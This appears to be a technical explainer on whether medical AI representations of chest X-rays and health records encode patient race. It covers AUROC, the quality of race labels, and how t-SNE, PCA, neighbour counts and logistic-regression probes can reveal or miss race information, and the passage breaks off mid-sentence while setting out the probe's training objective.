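# Race information in learned patient representations: t-SNE plots, probes and tests of whether a model relies on it

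## What a patient representation is, and what it means for it to contain race

Medical AI models estimate, for example, the chance that a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs or that a patient in an emergency department will need a hospital bed. Most work in two stages. The first turns the patient's scan, notes or record into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and the second turns the representation into a prediction. Researchers can often recover a patient's race from the representation, even when race wasn't an input to the model. Race is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which medical decisions should not improperly depend, so this raised the concern that models treat patients differently by race without anyone noticing. Recovering race doesn't settle whether they do, because a representation can contain information that doesn't affect the model's predictions.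 A model can also make more mistakes for one group than another for reasons that have little to do with whether its representation contains race.

### From an X-ray to a probability

A computer stores a chest X-ray as a grid of brightness values. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, fed such grids to DenseNet-121, a standard image network. The image passes through a long stack of layers, called the backbone, in which each layer transforms the output of the one before. Training adjusts the layers so that the network's predictions match the diagnoses in the training data as closely as possible. The representation of an X-ray is the set of 1,024 numbers that the network produces for it at the end of the backbone, in the next-to-last layer.

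The last layer is the prediction head. It multiplies each of the 1,024 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄z₁₀₂₄ + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here the z's are the representation, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. The networks that Glocker and colleagues trained had 14 such outputs, one for each label in the data, all computed from the same 1,024 numbers. The outputs for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and "no finding" differ only in how they weight those numbers.

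None of the 1,024 numbers is labeled or reserved for a feature such as heart size or race, so nobody can read a patient's race directly from the list. If the representation contains race, it does so as a pattern spread over many numbers, and the weights in the head may use that pattern or cancel it out.

Health records go through the same two stages. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) started with the complaint staff typed in when a patient arrived at the emergency department. They turned the text into 1,018 word scores, which give rare words more weight, and two network layers condensed these into 32 numbers. The model then joined the 32 numbers to 13 others, including age, sex, blood pressure and heart rate, and a further layer and a head produced a probability of admission.

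Other systems keep the representation fixed and reuse it. *Clin-JEPA* (2026) computes embeddings from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care and uses the same ones for 34 prediction tasks. A model pretrained on broad data for this kind of reuse is called a foundation model, and any information about race in its representations is available to every predictor built on them. Records written as text can go through a general text-embedding model instead. In *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning* (2026), the prompt states the clinical question (e.g. will this patient develop lupus within a year?) both before and after the record, and a simple classifier makes the prediction from the resulting embedding. That embedding depends on the question as well as the patient, so the result of a test for race under one question may not hold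 under another.

### Encoding, reliance and subgroup gaps

Suppose a doctor reads ankle X-rays after falls, and each film has the patient's date of birth printed in a corner. The film encodes age, because anyone who reads the date can work it out. The doctor may not rely on it, though, and we could test this by covering the corner and checking whether the readings change. If the doctor misses more fractures in patients over 70 than in younger ones, there is a subgroup gap.

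Any of these can occur without the others. The doctor may never look at the date and still miss more fractures in older patients, because thin bone makes a crack harder to see. Or the doctor may use age as a reason to look twice at an older patient's ankle, and miss fractures equally often in older and younger patients.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, give working definitions of the three ideas for a single frozen embedding. Encoding is how well a classifier can decode the attribute from the embedding. Dependence, their measure of reliance, is how much worse disease prediction gets after they subtract the part of the embedding that varies linearly with the attribute. Subgroup bias is a difference in the disease predictor's performance between groups. They add that their measure of dependence is a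 statistical association. A drop in performance does not prove that the model uses race itself, since it may use something in the image that is correlated with race.

### AUROC

Most studies evaluate both disease predictors and race classifiers by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains, AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it.

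Say a classifier scores five patients for the label "Black". The two Black patients get 0.8 and 0.4, and the other three get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes six pairs of one Black patient and one other patient. AUROC is the fraction of these pairs in which the Black patient has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. The patient with 0.8 scores higher in all three of their pairs, and the patient with 0.4 scores higher in two of three, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and perfect ranking gives 1.

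AUROC is easy to misread as a percentage of correct answers. If 50 of 1,000 patients are Black, a classifier that flags 90% of the Black patients and 10% of everyone else can have an AUROC above 0.95. But it flags 45 Black patients and 95 others, so about two-thirds of its flags are wrong. AUROC also does not depend on the cut-off for calling a patient ill, so two groups can have the same AUROC and quite different rates of missed disease.

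### What the race label records

Race in these datasets is a field in a hospital database. Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, define race as a social, political and legal construct that combines how others see a person with how the person self-identifies, and they describe their labels as self-reported. That description probably overstates what is known about the labels in MIMIC, a widely used collection of records and X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to MIMIC's *admissions table* documentation, race comes from the hospital's admission, discharge and transfer database, which has a new entry for each stay, and demographic entries may change between stays. The documentation doesn't identify who chose the category. Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025), in *Standardization and accuracy of race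 and ethnicity data*, describe research in which hospital clerks assigned race by observation, often from a patient's last name or appearance. *Drop the shortcuts*, a study based on MIMIC, lists the way hospitals assign race as a limitation.

The race label is wrong much more often for some groups than for others. *Frequency of Discordant Documentation of Patient Race and Ethnicity* (Salhi, Macy and colleagues, 2024) found that the recorded race or ethnicity changed between visits for 1.7% of adults and 7.0% of children who returned to emergency departments in Michigan. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* (Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues, 2026) linked the primary care records of 5.86 million Americans to their census and survey answers. Race was missing from the health record for 19.3% of them, and the two sources disagreed for 8.0% of those with an entry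 in both. Disagreement was low for White, Black and Asian patients and much higher for Native American, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients. Of the people listed as multiracial in either source, only 0.5% were listed as multiracial in both. Census answers are also imperfect, since 5.1% of people gave different answers to two Census Bureau questionnaires at most a few years apart.

Researchers then merge or drop some of the categories. Licoppe and colleagues found 33 race entries in MIMIC's emergency data and kept only the first word of each, which left White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Other. Kim and colleagues took each patient's most frequent known entry, sorted the entries into four groups, and used only Black and White patients to measure encoding and dependence. Gichoya and colleagues left out Hispanic patients, because the datasets recorded them inconsistently, and Native American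 patients, because there were too few. Race was unknown for 15.3% of their patients in MIMIC and 28.2% in CheXpert, a chest X-ray collection from Stanford.

The National Academies, in *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025), call race a social construct and an unsuitable proxy for biological mechanisms. But race correlates with much of what medical data record. In the MIMIC X-rays that Glocker and colleagues used, 27% of scans from White patients were labeled with pleural effusion, compared with 16% of scans from Black patients. The Black patients were also younger on average and more often female. In the emergency data, 43.4% of visits by White patients ended in admission, compared with 28.6% for Black patients and 25.0% for Hispanic patients. Racial makeup also differs between hospitals. Black patients made up 4.8% of the CheXpert patients in the 2022 study and 46.8%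 of those from Emory University in Atlanta. Anything in a representation that tracks age, pleural effusion or the hospital will therefore track the race label to some extent.

A high score shows only that a classifier can recover race from an embedding as a hospital's coarse administrative category, which is neither ancestry nor biology. Results for three large groups are also weak evidence about patients outside them.

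Mislabelling also limits the AUROC a classifier can reach. If a fraction a of the patients recorded as Black and a fraction b of those recorded as not Black are in the wrong category, and the errors are unrelated to the image, a perfect classifier can reach only 1 − (a + b)/2. Errors of 5% on each side would limit it to 0.95. An AUROC of 0.98 therefore implies that a and b add up to no more than 0.04, so random mislabelling can't be common in such data. This limit doesn't apply when the errors are related to the image. If clerks record race by appearance, their errors follow appearance, and a classifier that picks up related cues will score well against labels that some of the patients would reject.

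### How the concern arose

By 2022 several groups had reported that medical AI performed differently by race. Gichoya and colleagues cite chest X-ray models that were less accurate for some racial groups, although the X-ray was their only input. Radiologists tacitly assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from such an image. Gichoya and colleagues tested whether a network could, which would suggest a mechanism for the disparities.

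They trained networks to predict self-reported race from three large chest X-ray collections: MIMIC-CXR (53,073 patients), CheXpert (65,400) and Emory's (90,518). On new patients from the same collection, the networks reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for Asian, Black and White patients. On another institution's X-rays, they reached 0.91 to 0.98, with the lowest figures for Asian patients at Emory. The result is therefore hard to attribute to one hospital's practices. Networks could also predict race from chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and, less accurately, from mammograms (0.81).

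The networks may have been using ordinary differences between groups, such as body size or illness. Gichoya and colleagues tested several of these by trying to predict race from them without the image.

| Input used to predict race | AUROC | AUROC from the images |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index (CheXpert) | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Diagnosis labels (MIMIC-CXR) | up to 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Breast density and age (Emory mammograms) | 0.61 | 0.81 |
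| Age, sex, disease and body build together (Emory X-rays) | 0.65 | above 0.95 |

None comes close. The networks also did about as well on X-rays labelled "no finding" as on the full MIMIC set. Clipping the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density left the AUROC for Black patients at 0.96 in MIMIC and about 0.95 in CheXpert. These tests rule out the listed factors, in the crude form hospitals record them, as the main source of the signal. They can't rule out a finer anatomical or technical difference that no one recorded, so the paper's statement that race detection is "not due to proxies" is stronger than the tests support.

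Damaging the images didn't remove the signal either. AUROC stayed above 0.95 at resolutions of 160 × 160 pixels or more, and some information survived at 4 × 4. Adding noise lowered AUROC to 0.74–0.80, and blurring lowered it to 0.64–0.72. In most cases, one ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. Performance held up even when a filter removed broad shapes and left fine texture, producing images that the radiologist co-authors could no longer identify as X-rays. Models can also identify race from clinical notes with the explicit references removed, according to MIT EECS's *Artificial intelligence predicts patients’ race from their medical images*.

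However, an earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues reached only 0.66 on 1,296 chest X-rays from a single institution. It used a network trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and refitted only the final layers. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that this refitting lowered accuracy, but they couldn't check because they had no access to the data.

Gichoya and colleagues trained these networks to find race. That training adjusted every layer of the backbone to pick up whatever in the pixels separates the groups, so the results show that X-rays contain the information and that a network can learn to extract it. A network trained to detect pleural effusion is not rewarded for preserving race and might discard it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to freeze the disease network's backbone and fit a new head that predicts race from the numbers the backbone already produces, as *The limits of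 fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* did for several diseases. Gichoya and colleagues also ran a test of this kind, though Glocker and colleagues dispute what it showed.

The 2022 paper says in its discussion that the work established no new disparities in performance, but a few sentences later it says that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes by race. The race-recognition experiments can't support the second statement, because the networks in them never predicted a disease.

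## Drawing and reading a t-SNE plot of patients

Researchers usually plot a frozen representation before they train anything on it. A list of 1,024 numbers is a point in 1,024 dimensions, which nobody can draw, so they use a method that gives each patient a position on a flat page. They then colour the dots by race. Glocker and colleagues inspected their chest X-ray networks partly in this way. If the colours separate, the representation contains race or something that tracks it. If the colours mix, the representation may still contain race, although papers often conclude that it doesn't.

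The most popular method is t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008. Its only input is the representations, and the researcher colours the dots by race afterwards.

### How t-SNE places the dots

Call patient i's representation xᵢ. t-SNE first converts the distances from patient i to all the other patients into probabilities that add up to 1:

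p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

A close patient gets a high probability and a distant one gets a probability near zero. The width σᵢ sets how fast the probability falls with distance. For example, if three other patients are at distances 1, 2 and 3, their probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01 with σᵢ = 1, and 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18 with σᵢ = 2.

The user doesn't choose σᵢ directly. Instead the user sets the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count:

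perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

If the probability is spread evenly over 30 patients, the perplexity is 30. In the example, it is 1.7 for the narrow width and 2.8 for the wide one. For each patient, the program searches for the σᵢ that gives the requested perplexity, so σᵢ is small where patients are crowded and large where they are sparse.

Next, t-SNE averages the two directions, with n the number of patients:

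pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

*Conditional t-SNE* (Kang, García García and colleagues, 2020) explains that this averaging matters for outliers. No other patient has an outlier as a near neighbour, so without the averaging an outlier's position would hardly affect the fit and could be more or less random.

On the page, patient i has a position yᵢ with two coordinates. t-SNE computes a second set of similarities from these positions:

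qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

This is a Student-t curve, the "t" in the name, and it falls off much more slowly than the Gaussian curve in the first formula. The algorithm then looks for the layout that minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets:

KL = Σᵢ≠ⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

The divergence is zero when the two sets match exactly. A pair of close neighbours (large pᵢⱼ) drawn far apart (small qᵢⱼ) adds a large term. If two patients are far apart in the representation, pᵢⱼ is close to zero, and their own term stays close to zero wherever their dots are on the plot. So t-SNE prioritises preserving near neighbours over preserving larger distances.

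The program starts from some arrangement of the dots and moves them in small steps that lower the divergence. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, split each step into an attraction between pairs with high pᵢⱼ and a repulsion between all pairs. Programs typically multiply the attraction by 12 early in the run, perhaps for the first 100 of 1,000 steps, so that groups pull together before the layout spreads out. Eventually the dots settle into an arrangement that no small move improves. Many such arrangements exist, and the starting positions affect which one the program reaches.

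### What the gaps, sizes and axes mean

The axes don't correspond to anything about the patients, because rotating or flipping the whole plot leaves every distance between dots, and therefore the divergence, unchanged.

The size of a cluster means little because σᵢ adapts to how crowded each region is, so a tight group and a loose one can both appear as medium-sized blobs. Some papers still interpret it. For example, *PRISM* (2023) compares t-SNE plots of patients in MIMIC-IV, the current version of the Boston records, with and without a correction for missing data. The patients who died form a more compact cluster with the correction, and *PRISM* presents this as evidence of better representations, but the plot can't support that conclusion.

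Readers trust the gaps in a t-SNE plot more than any other feature, but t-SNE stretches them. Two patients who are one σ apart have a Gaussian similarity of 0.61 before normalisation, and two who are three σ apart have a similarity of 0.011. The Student-t curve gives the same values when the dots are 0.8 and 9.4 units apart, so a threefold difference in distance becomes nearly twelvefold in the plot.

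*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding the same constant C to every squared distance in the data leaves the t-SNE plot unchanged. The addition multiplies each exponential in the formula for p(j|i) by the same factor, exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels between the numerator and denominator, so the probabilities stay the same. Data with squared distances of 1 within groups and 9 between them therefore give the same plot as data with 1,001 and 1,009. In the first dataset, points in different groups are three times as far apart as points in the same group. In the second, the distances are 31.6 within groups and 31.8 between them, so there is hardly any grouping.

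Bergam and colleagues use this to prove that any clustered t-SNE plot could have come from data in which the clusters are as weakly separated as you like. They also built such an impostor dataset for a real dataset of 2,638 cells. Its plot was almost indistinguishable from the original, although its clusters were far weaker. The impostor kept the ranking of each cell's neighbours from nearest to farthest, which is what a t-SNE plot mostly reflects. A clean gap between Black and White patients would suggest that patients' nearest neighbours tend to share their race, but it wouldn't show how large the difference between the groups is compared with the differences among patients of the same race.

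The same paper proves that t-SNE can't draw one point far away from all the others, however extreme it is in the data. In practice, the plots often put outliers inside an ordinary cluster, so an unusual patient, or one with a corrupted scan, may not stand out.

### How PCA differs

PCA (principal component analysis) is older and simpler than t-SNE. It finds the direction in which the representations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. A PCA plot shows each patient's position along the first two directions.

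Each axis of a PCA plot is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, so it has a definite meaning, though that meaning may be hard to describe. Running PCA twice on the same data gives the same plot, apart from a possible flip. PCA projects the data, which can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so two patients are at least as far apart in the representation as they are on the plot.

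A PCA plot leaves out any variation outside its two directions. Li and Mossel generated ten clusters of 100 points, all equally far from one another. Ten equidistant centres need nine dimensions, so the clusters overlap on the PCA plot, while t-SNE separates all ten. It's worth drawing both plots, because a gap in PCA is more trustworthy than one in t-SNE, but t-SNE can reveal groups that overlap in PCA.

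### Choices that change the picture

Each patient should appear only once in the plot, because two X-rays of the same person usually have similar representations and nearly always have the same race label. A patient with twenty scans therefore becomes a small single-colour cluster. In *A convolutional neural network-based model that predicts acute graft-versus-host disease*, each dot is one transplant patient. In *Explainable deep learning for disease activity prediction in chronic inflammatory joint diseases*, each dot is a patient at one point in time, so the same person can appear repeatedly. That plot also mixes training patients with new ones. Plotting only new patients is safer for questions about race, because a network can fit its training patients in ways that don't carry over to others.

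Small groups need deliberate sampling. *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* (Lu and Xu, 2026) uses hospital records of people with diabetes, of which 76,099 are from Caucasian patients, 19,210 from African American patients, 2,037 from Hispanic patients and 641 from Asian patients. A random sample of 1,000 would include about seven records from Asian patients, too few to show a pattern. Drawing 500 records from each group fixes this, but the plot then no longer reflects the hospital's population, and any comparison with chance has to use the new proportions. The groups may also still differ in other ways, as they do in age and pleural effusion in the MIMIC X-rays, so a second plot with patients matched on age, sex and diagnosis is useful.

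The perplexity has to suit the number of patients. *KRAS, NRAS, and BRAF mutation prevalence, clinicopathological association, and their application* used values between 8 and 15 for 190 people with colorectal cancer. A value of 30 is common for larger sets. If a group has fewer members than the perplexity, t-SNE counts some patients outside the group as neighbours of each member, so seven patients plotted at a perplexity of 30 can't easily form their own cluster. Li and Mossel prove that once the perplexity reaches n − 1, where n is the number of patients, the best possible layout puts every patient on the same spot. Plots at 10, 30 and 100 would show whether a pattern depends on this setting.

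Kang and colleagues note that every run of t-SNE gives a different plot, although the overall structure is usually very similar. Many programs sensibly start from the PCA layout to make the result reproducible, but that plot can still be one of many that fit about equally well. *Artificial intelligence-integrated multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification* is a good example of reporting because it gives the perplexity (30), the number of steps (1,000) and the random seed (42), and presents the plots only as illustration. Researchers looking for race in a t-SNE plot should show several seeds. Picking the seed with the clearest separation isn't safe, and neither is picking the one with the lowest divergence, since *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) found that a lower divergence does not mean a better picture of the clusters.

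Plotting order affects how numerous a group looks, because later dots cover earlier ones. If 7% of patients are Black, their dots look numerous when the program draws them last and can vanish when it draws them first. Shuffling the order and using small, half-transparent dots avoids this, as does plotting each group in a separate panel.

Finally, the same layout should be coloured by several variables. *Transcriptome Transformer* does this for people with breast cancer, colouring one set of positions by age, tumour size, grade and subtype. Younger and older patients occupy distinct regions, as expected, because age was one of the variables the model learned to predict. For a race plot, other useful variables are age, sex, diagnosis, hospital and scanner. If the hospital colours follow the same pattern as the race colours, the race pattern may reflect differences between hospitals.

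### Counting neighbours

It's hard to judge by eye whether colours are mixed, especially when one makes up 7% of the dots. It's better to count how many of each Black patient's 30 nearest neighbours are Black, measuring distance in the full representation rather than on the plot. If 7% of all patients are Black, we would expect about two by chance (0.07 × 30 = 2.1). An average of six would mean that Black patients are nearly three times as common around other Black patients as expected by chance.

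A single patient's neighbours are weak evidence, because even if neighbours were purely random, about one patient in 18 would have five or more Black neighbours out of 30. The average over many patients matters more. Shuffling the race labels among the patients and recounting, a few hundred times, shows how far this average could vary by chance. A stricter version shuffles labels only among patients from the same hospital and age band. If the real average is still well above the shuffled ones, hospital and age (in the form recorded) don't fully explain the grouping.

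Kang and colleagues use a related measure, the normalized Laplacian score. They link each point to its nearest neighbours on the plot and measure how often linked points have different labels. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a low score means that points with the same label sit together. They also compute the score for shuffled labels, because it falls when one label is much more common than the other, even if the points aren't grouped by label. For example, if 7% of patients are Black, two patients picked at random have the same "Black or not" label 87% of the time, so 90% of neighbours sharing a label would be only slightly more than chance.

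### How a plot misses race

t-SNE starts from total distances, and a difference between groups can be large in one direction while hardly affecting the total. Suppose a representation has 100 independent directions. Within each of two racial groups, values along every direction follow a normal distribution with variance 1. The groups differ in one direction only, where their averages are 2 units apart.

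Two patients from the same group have an expected squared difference of 2 in each direction, or 200 in total. For two patients from different groups, the separation adds 2² = 4, for a total of 204. These totals vary between pairs with a standard deviation of about 28, so a random pair from different groups is farther apart than a random pair from the same group only about 54% of the time. The two groups would look like one mixed cloud on a t-SNE plot.

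A linear classifier can ignore the 99 useless directions. Along the remaining one, the difference between a random member of one group and a random member of the other has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so the best linear classifier reaches an AUROC of Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Race is easy to recover from this representation, even though the groups don't separate in the plot.

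Counting neighbours works somewhat better. With 2,000 patients split evenly between two groups, roughly 59% of a patient's 30 nearest neighbours are from the same group, compared with 50% by chance. The difference is clear when averaged over all the patients, but it still makes race look much harder to recover than it is.

PCA would show the separation between the groups here. With groups of equal size, the total variance in the separating direction is 2 (1 within the groups and 1 from the gap between them), and every other direction has a variance of 1. Given enough patients, the separating direction would be the first axis of the plot. But in real representations, the variance isn't so even across the other directions. If two of them had a variance of 5, because of illness or the patient's position in the scanner, they would become the plot's two axes, and the PCA plot wouldn't show race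 either.

Strong structure can also hide weaker structure in t-SNE. Kang and colleagues generated 1,000 points that fall into five clusters along some dimensions and, independently, into four clusters along others. The t-SNE plot showed the five clusters, but points from each of the other four were scattered across them and would not have formed visible groups however they were coloured. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* gives real datasets in which t-SNE misses clear clusters at every perplexity tried.

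*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best demonstration in medical imaging. CLIP-based models learn by matching images to text, here X-rays to radiologists' reports. Sourget and colleagues used six of these models to compute representations of chest X-rays from the MIMIC test set. In PCA plots, X-rays and reports formed two well-separated groups for most of the models. The same plots showed no clear pattern when coloured by sex, race or age.

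They then trained three kinds of simple classifier to predict these attributes from the image representations: a linear one, one that looks only at nearest neighbours (k-NN), and a small neural network with one hidden layer. Here are the average AUROCs for race:

| Model | Linear | Nearest neighbours | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| BioViL | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
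| BioViL-T | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| CheXzero | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The small network recovered race from all six models, with AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.80. The nearest-neighbour classifier was close to guessing for almost all of them. Sourget and colleagues didn't use t-SNE, but if a patient's neighbours predict race so poorly, a method that preserves neighbours is unlikely to show it.

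The other attributes were easier to recover. For sex, AUROCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.98 with the linear classifier, 0.56 to 0.89 with nearest neighbours and 0.86 to 0.97 with the network. For age, the ranges were 0.65 to 0.87, 0.54 to 0.77 and 0.77 to 0.84. In MedImageInsight, the linear classifier told men from women almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98, even though the PCA plot showed no separation by sex.

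Sourget and colleagues also compared the average representations of different groups, such as White and Black patients. The differences were small and spread over many dimensions, whereas the gap between images and text was concentrated in a few. A PCA plot shows differences concentrated in a few dimensions but tends to miss small ones spread over many.

Looking at nearest neighbours has the same weakness with patient records. In *Debias-CLR*, Agarwal, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) turned the diagnoses, procedure reports and vital signs of 1,200 people with heart failure into representations of 2,136 numbers, then used these to predict whether each patient was Hispanic. A nearest-neighbour classifier was right 66.8% of the time, logistic regression 76.7% and a random forest (which combines many decision trees) 84.1%. These accuracies may be too high, because the patients had about two hospital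 stays each, and a classifier trained on one stay may identify the same patient in the other. But the gap between the methods is large, and anyone who looked only at neighbours would have underestimated how much the records reveal about ethnicity.

### When clusters follow the hospital

A plot can also mislead in the other direction, when the colours separate by race but the patients are grouped by something else that differs between races, most obviously hospital. Suppose we plot equal numbers of X-ray patients from Stanford (4.8% Black) and Emory (46.8% Black), and the representation separates the two hospitals perfectly because of their equipment but contains no other information about race. About 91% of the Black patients would then be in the Emory cluster. If we coloured the plot only by race, it would look like strong evidence that the model had learned race.

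Pathology models do group images this way. Laboratories differ in how they stain and scan the thin slices of tissue that pathologists examine. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten foundation models on 2,000 small images of tissue from five cancer types and five medical centres. They drew one t-SNE plot per model and coloured it first by cancer type and then by medical centre. The dots showed some grouping by cancer type but in general grouped more clearly by centre, and for a model called Phikon-v2 the separation by centre was almost perfect. A linear classifier identified the centre from Phikon-v2's representations 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time.

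To put a number on this, de Jong and colleagues took the 50 nearest neighbours of each image and calculated a robustness index:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same medical centre)

An index below 1 means the images group more strongly by centre than by cancer type. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and of the ten models only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. The grouping also affected predictions. When a nearest-neighbour classifier built on Phikon-v2 got the cancer type wrong, the closest misleading neighbours came from the image's own centre more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

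The index works well for this dataset because the chance that two random images match is 21% for cancer type and also 21% for centre. However, each slide contributed ten images, which share both cancer type and centre, so neighbours from the same slide add equally to both counts and pull the index slightly towards 1.

Anyone adapting this measure to race would first need to correct for chance. With 7% Black patients and five hospitals of equal size, random neighbours match on race 87% of the time and on hospital 20% of the time. The raw ratio of race matches to hospital matches would therefore be above 4 even for a representation with no structure. Dividing each count by the count expected by chance corrects for this.

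The way researchers choose the inputs can also produce race clusters. *Comparing self‐reported race and genetic ancestry for identifying potential differentially methylated sites* used t-SNE to plot 393 endometrial tumours, 99 from Black patients and 294 from White patients, and the tumours formed two clusters by race. The inputs were 704 sites in the genome where a chemical mark on the DNA differed between the two groups, so this split was almost guaranteed.

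### Removing a known factor from the plot

Colouring the points by hospital reveals a confounder but doesn't show the other structure it hides. Kang and colleagues developed conditional t-SNE to show that structure. The user supplies a label for each point, such as the hospital, and the method looks for a layout that shows what the label doesn't explain.

It changes only the similarities on the page. Pairs with the same label have their similarity multiplied by a constant α′ greater than 1, and pairs with different labels by a constant β′ smaller than 1:

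rᵢⱼ = α′qᵢⱼ / S if i and j share a label, and β′qᵢⱼ / S if they don't

S normalises the r's so that they add up to 1. The method minimises the divergence between p and r instead of p and q. If a fraction s of all pairs share a label, the constants must satisfy α′s + β′(1 − s) = 1. For two hospitals of equal size, s is about one half, so setting α′ to 1.5 makes β′ equal to 0.5. Two patients from the same hospital then get three times the weight of two patients from different hospitals at the same distance on the page. Patients from the same hospital therefore no longer have to sit close together for the layout to fit, and other similarities determine their positions. Setting both constants to 1 gives ordinary t-SNE.

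In one test, Kang and colleagues used census data on 1,000 people, with six attributes including gender, income and ethnicity (recorded as white or other). Ordinary t-SNE grouped people by the combination of those three. When they supplied ethnicity as the known label, the clusters contained a mix of ethnicities. When they supplied both gender and ethnicity, two clusters remained, divided by income.

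For patients, the natural use is to supply the hospital as the label and colour the points by race. If the race clusters remain, the hospital alone doesn't explain them. If they disappear, the separation on the original plot probably came from the hospital, though race could still be present in a form that no plot shows. If race itself is supplied as the label, the colours will mix because the method pushes patients of the same race apart, so the mixing isn't evidence that the representation lacks race information.

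### Plots before and after debiasing

Papers that try to remove demographic information from a model often include t-SNE plots coloured by race, where separate groups before the removal and mixed groups after it look persuasive. In *FairREAD*, Gao, Hao and Zhou (2024) trained a network to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays while penalising it for keeping information about sex, age and race. They compared t-SNE plots for this network and an ordinary one, both coloured by demographic subgroup. The subgroups did not form distinct clusters in the plot for their network, and they concluded that the encoder "successfully removes demographic information from the representation".

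The plot can't show that, because the 100-direction example would look just as mixed, at an AUROC of 0.92. Race is especially hard to see in Gao and colleagues' plot because their subgroups combined sex, two age bands and White or non-White, which makes eight colours. They noticed that patients with and without an enlarged heart were also harder to tell apart on the new plot, so part of the mixing may come from a representation that separates everything less sharply.

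Njih, Fodjo and colleagues (2026), in *MIFR*, treat a t-SNE plot as evidence of fairness. Their model classifies skin lesions, and its training penalises it for keeping information about skin tone. On a plot of test images from the same two collections as the training data, skin tones mixed almost perfectly within each disease cluster, which they describe as "confirming fairness". They also report the ratio of the lowest to the highest accuracy across skin tones, where 1 means equal accuracy. This ratio was 0.87 on those images but only 0.54 on an outside dataset. Their baseline without any of the fairness training had a better ratio on the outside dataset, 0.61, although its absolute gap in accuracy was larger, at 21 percentage points compared with 14. Njih and colleagues suggest that the ratio dropped because the outside dataset has a different mix of diseases. Even if they are right, the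 well-mixed plot did not predict how evenly the model would perform on new patients.

Lu and Xu trained a model on patient records to predict whether a person with diabetes will return to hospital within 30 days. They trained it on one racial group at a time, tested it on the other three, and each time drew t-SNE plots for a baseline and for their fairness method. The baseline plots looked tangled, while their method gave more compact clusters with sharper boundaries. They concluded that the method captures stable features and reduces "bias-related variability". But the separation they describe is between outcome classes, so the plots don't show whether race is still in the representation. The evidence for fairness has to come from the error rates, which differed less between groups with their method. When they trained on African American patients, their equalised-odds measure dropped from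 0.182 to 0.057.

Tidier plots are a poor guide even to how well a model predicts the outcome. When Lu and Xu trained on Asian patients and tested on African American patients, the AUROC was 0.546 with both the baseline and the full method. Accuracy rose from 0.112 to 0.448, but most of that rise probably comes from a shift in predicted risks relative to the cut-off, because the ranking of patients did not improve.

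## Training a probe to measure race information

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict race from frozen representations. It gives a numerical score and can detect differences between groups that a t-SNE plot misses. But a careless split of the data, uneven groups or an overly flexible probe can produce a high score even when the representation contains little information about race.

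### Fitting the probe

The first step is to run each patient's data through the frozen model once and store the representations.

Next, the researcher divides the patients, rather than the scans, into training, validation and test sets. Otherwise, X-rays of the same person could be in both the training and test sets, and the probe could classify the test X-ray correctly by identifying the person.

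The standard probe is a logistic regression. Let zᵢ be patient i's representation, with each number rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among the training patients, and let yᵢ be 1 if the hospital recorded the patient as Black and 0 otherwise. The probe computes

pᵢ = σ(w·zᵢ + b)

where w holds one weight per number in the representation, b is a constant and σ is the same squashing function as in the prediction head. Training finds the w and b that minimise

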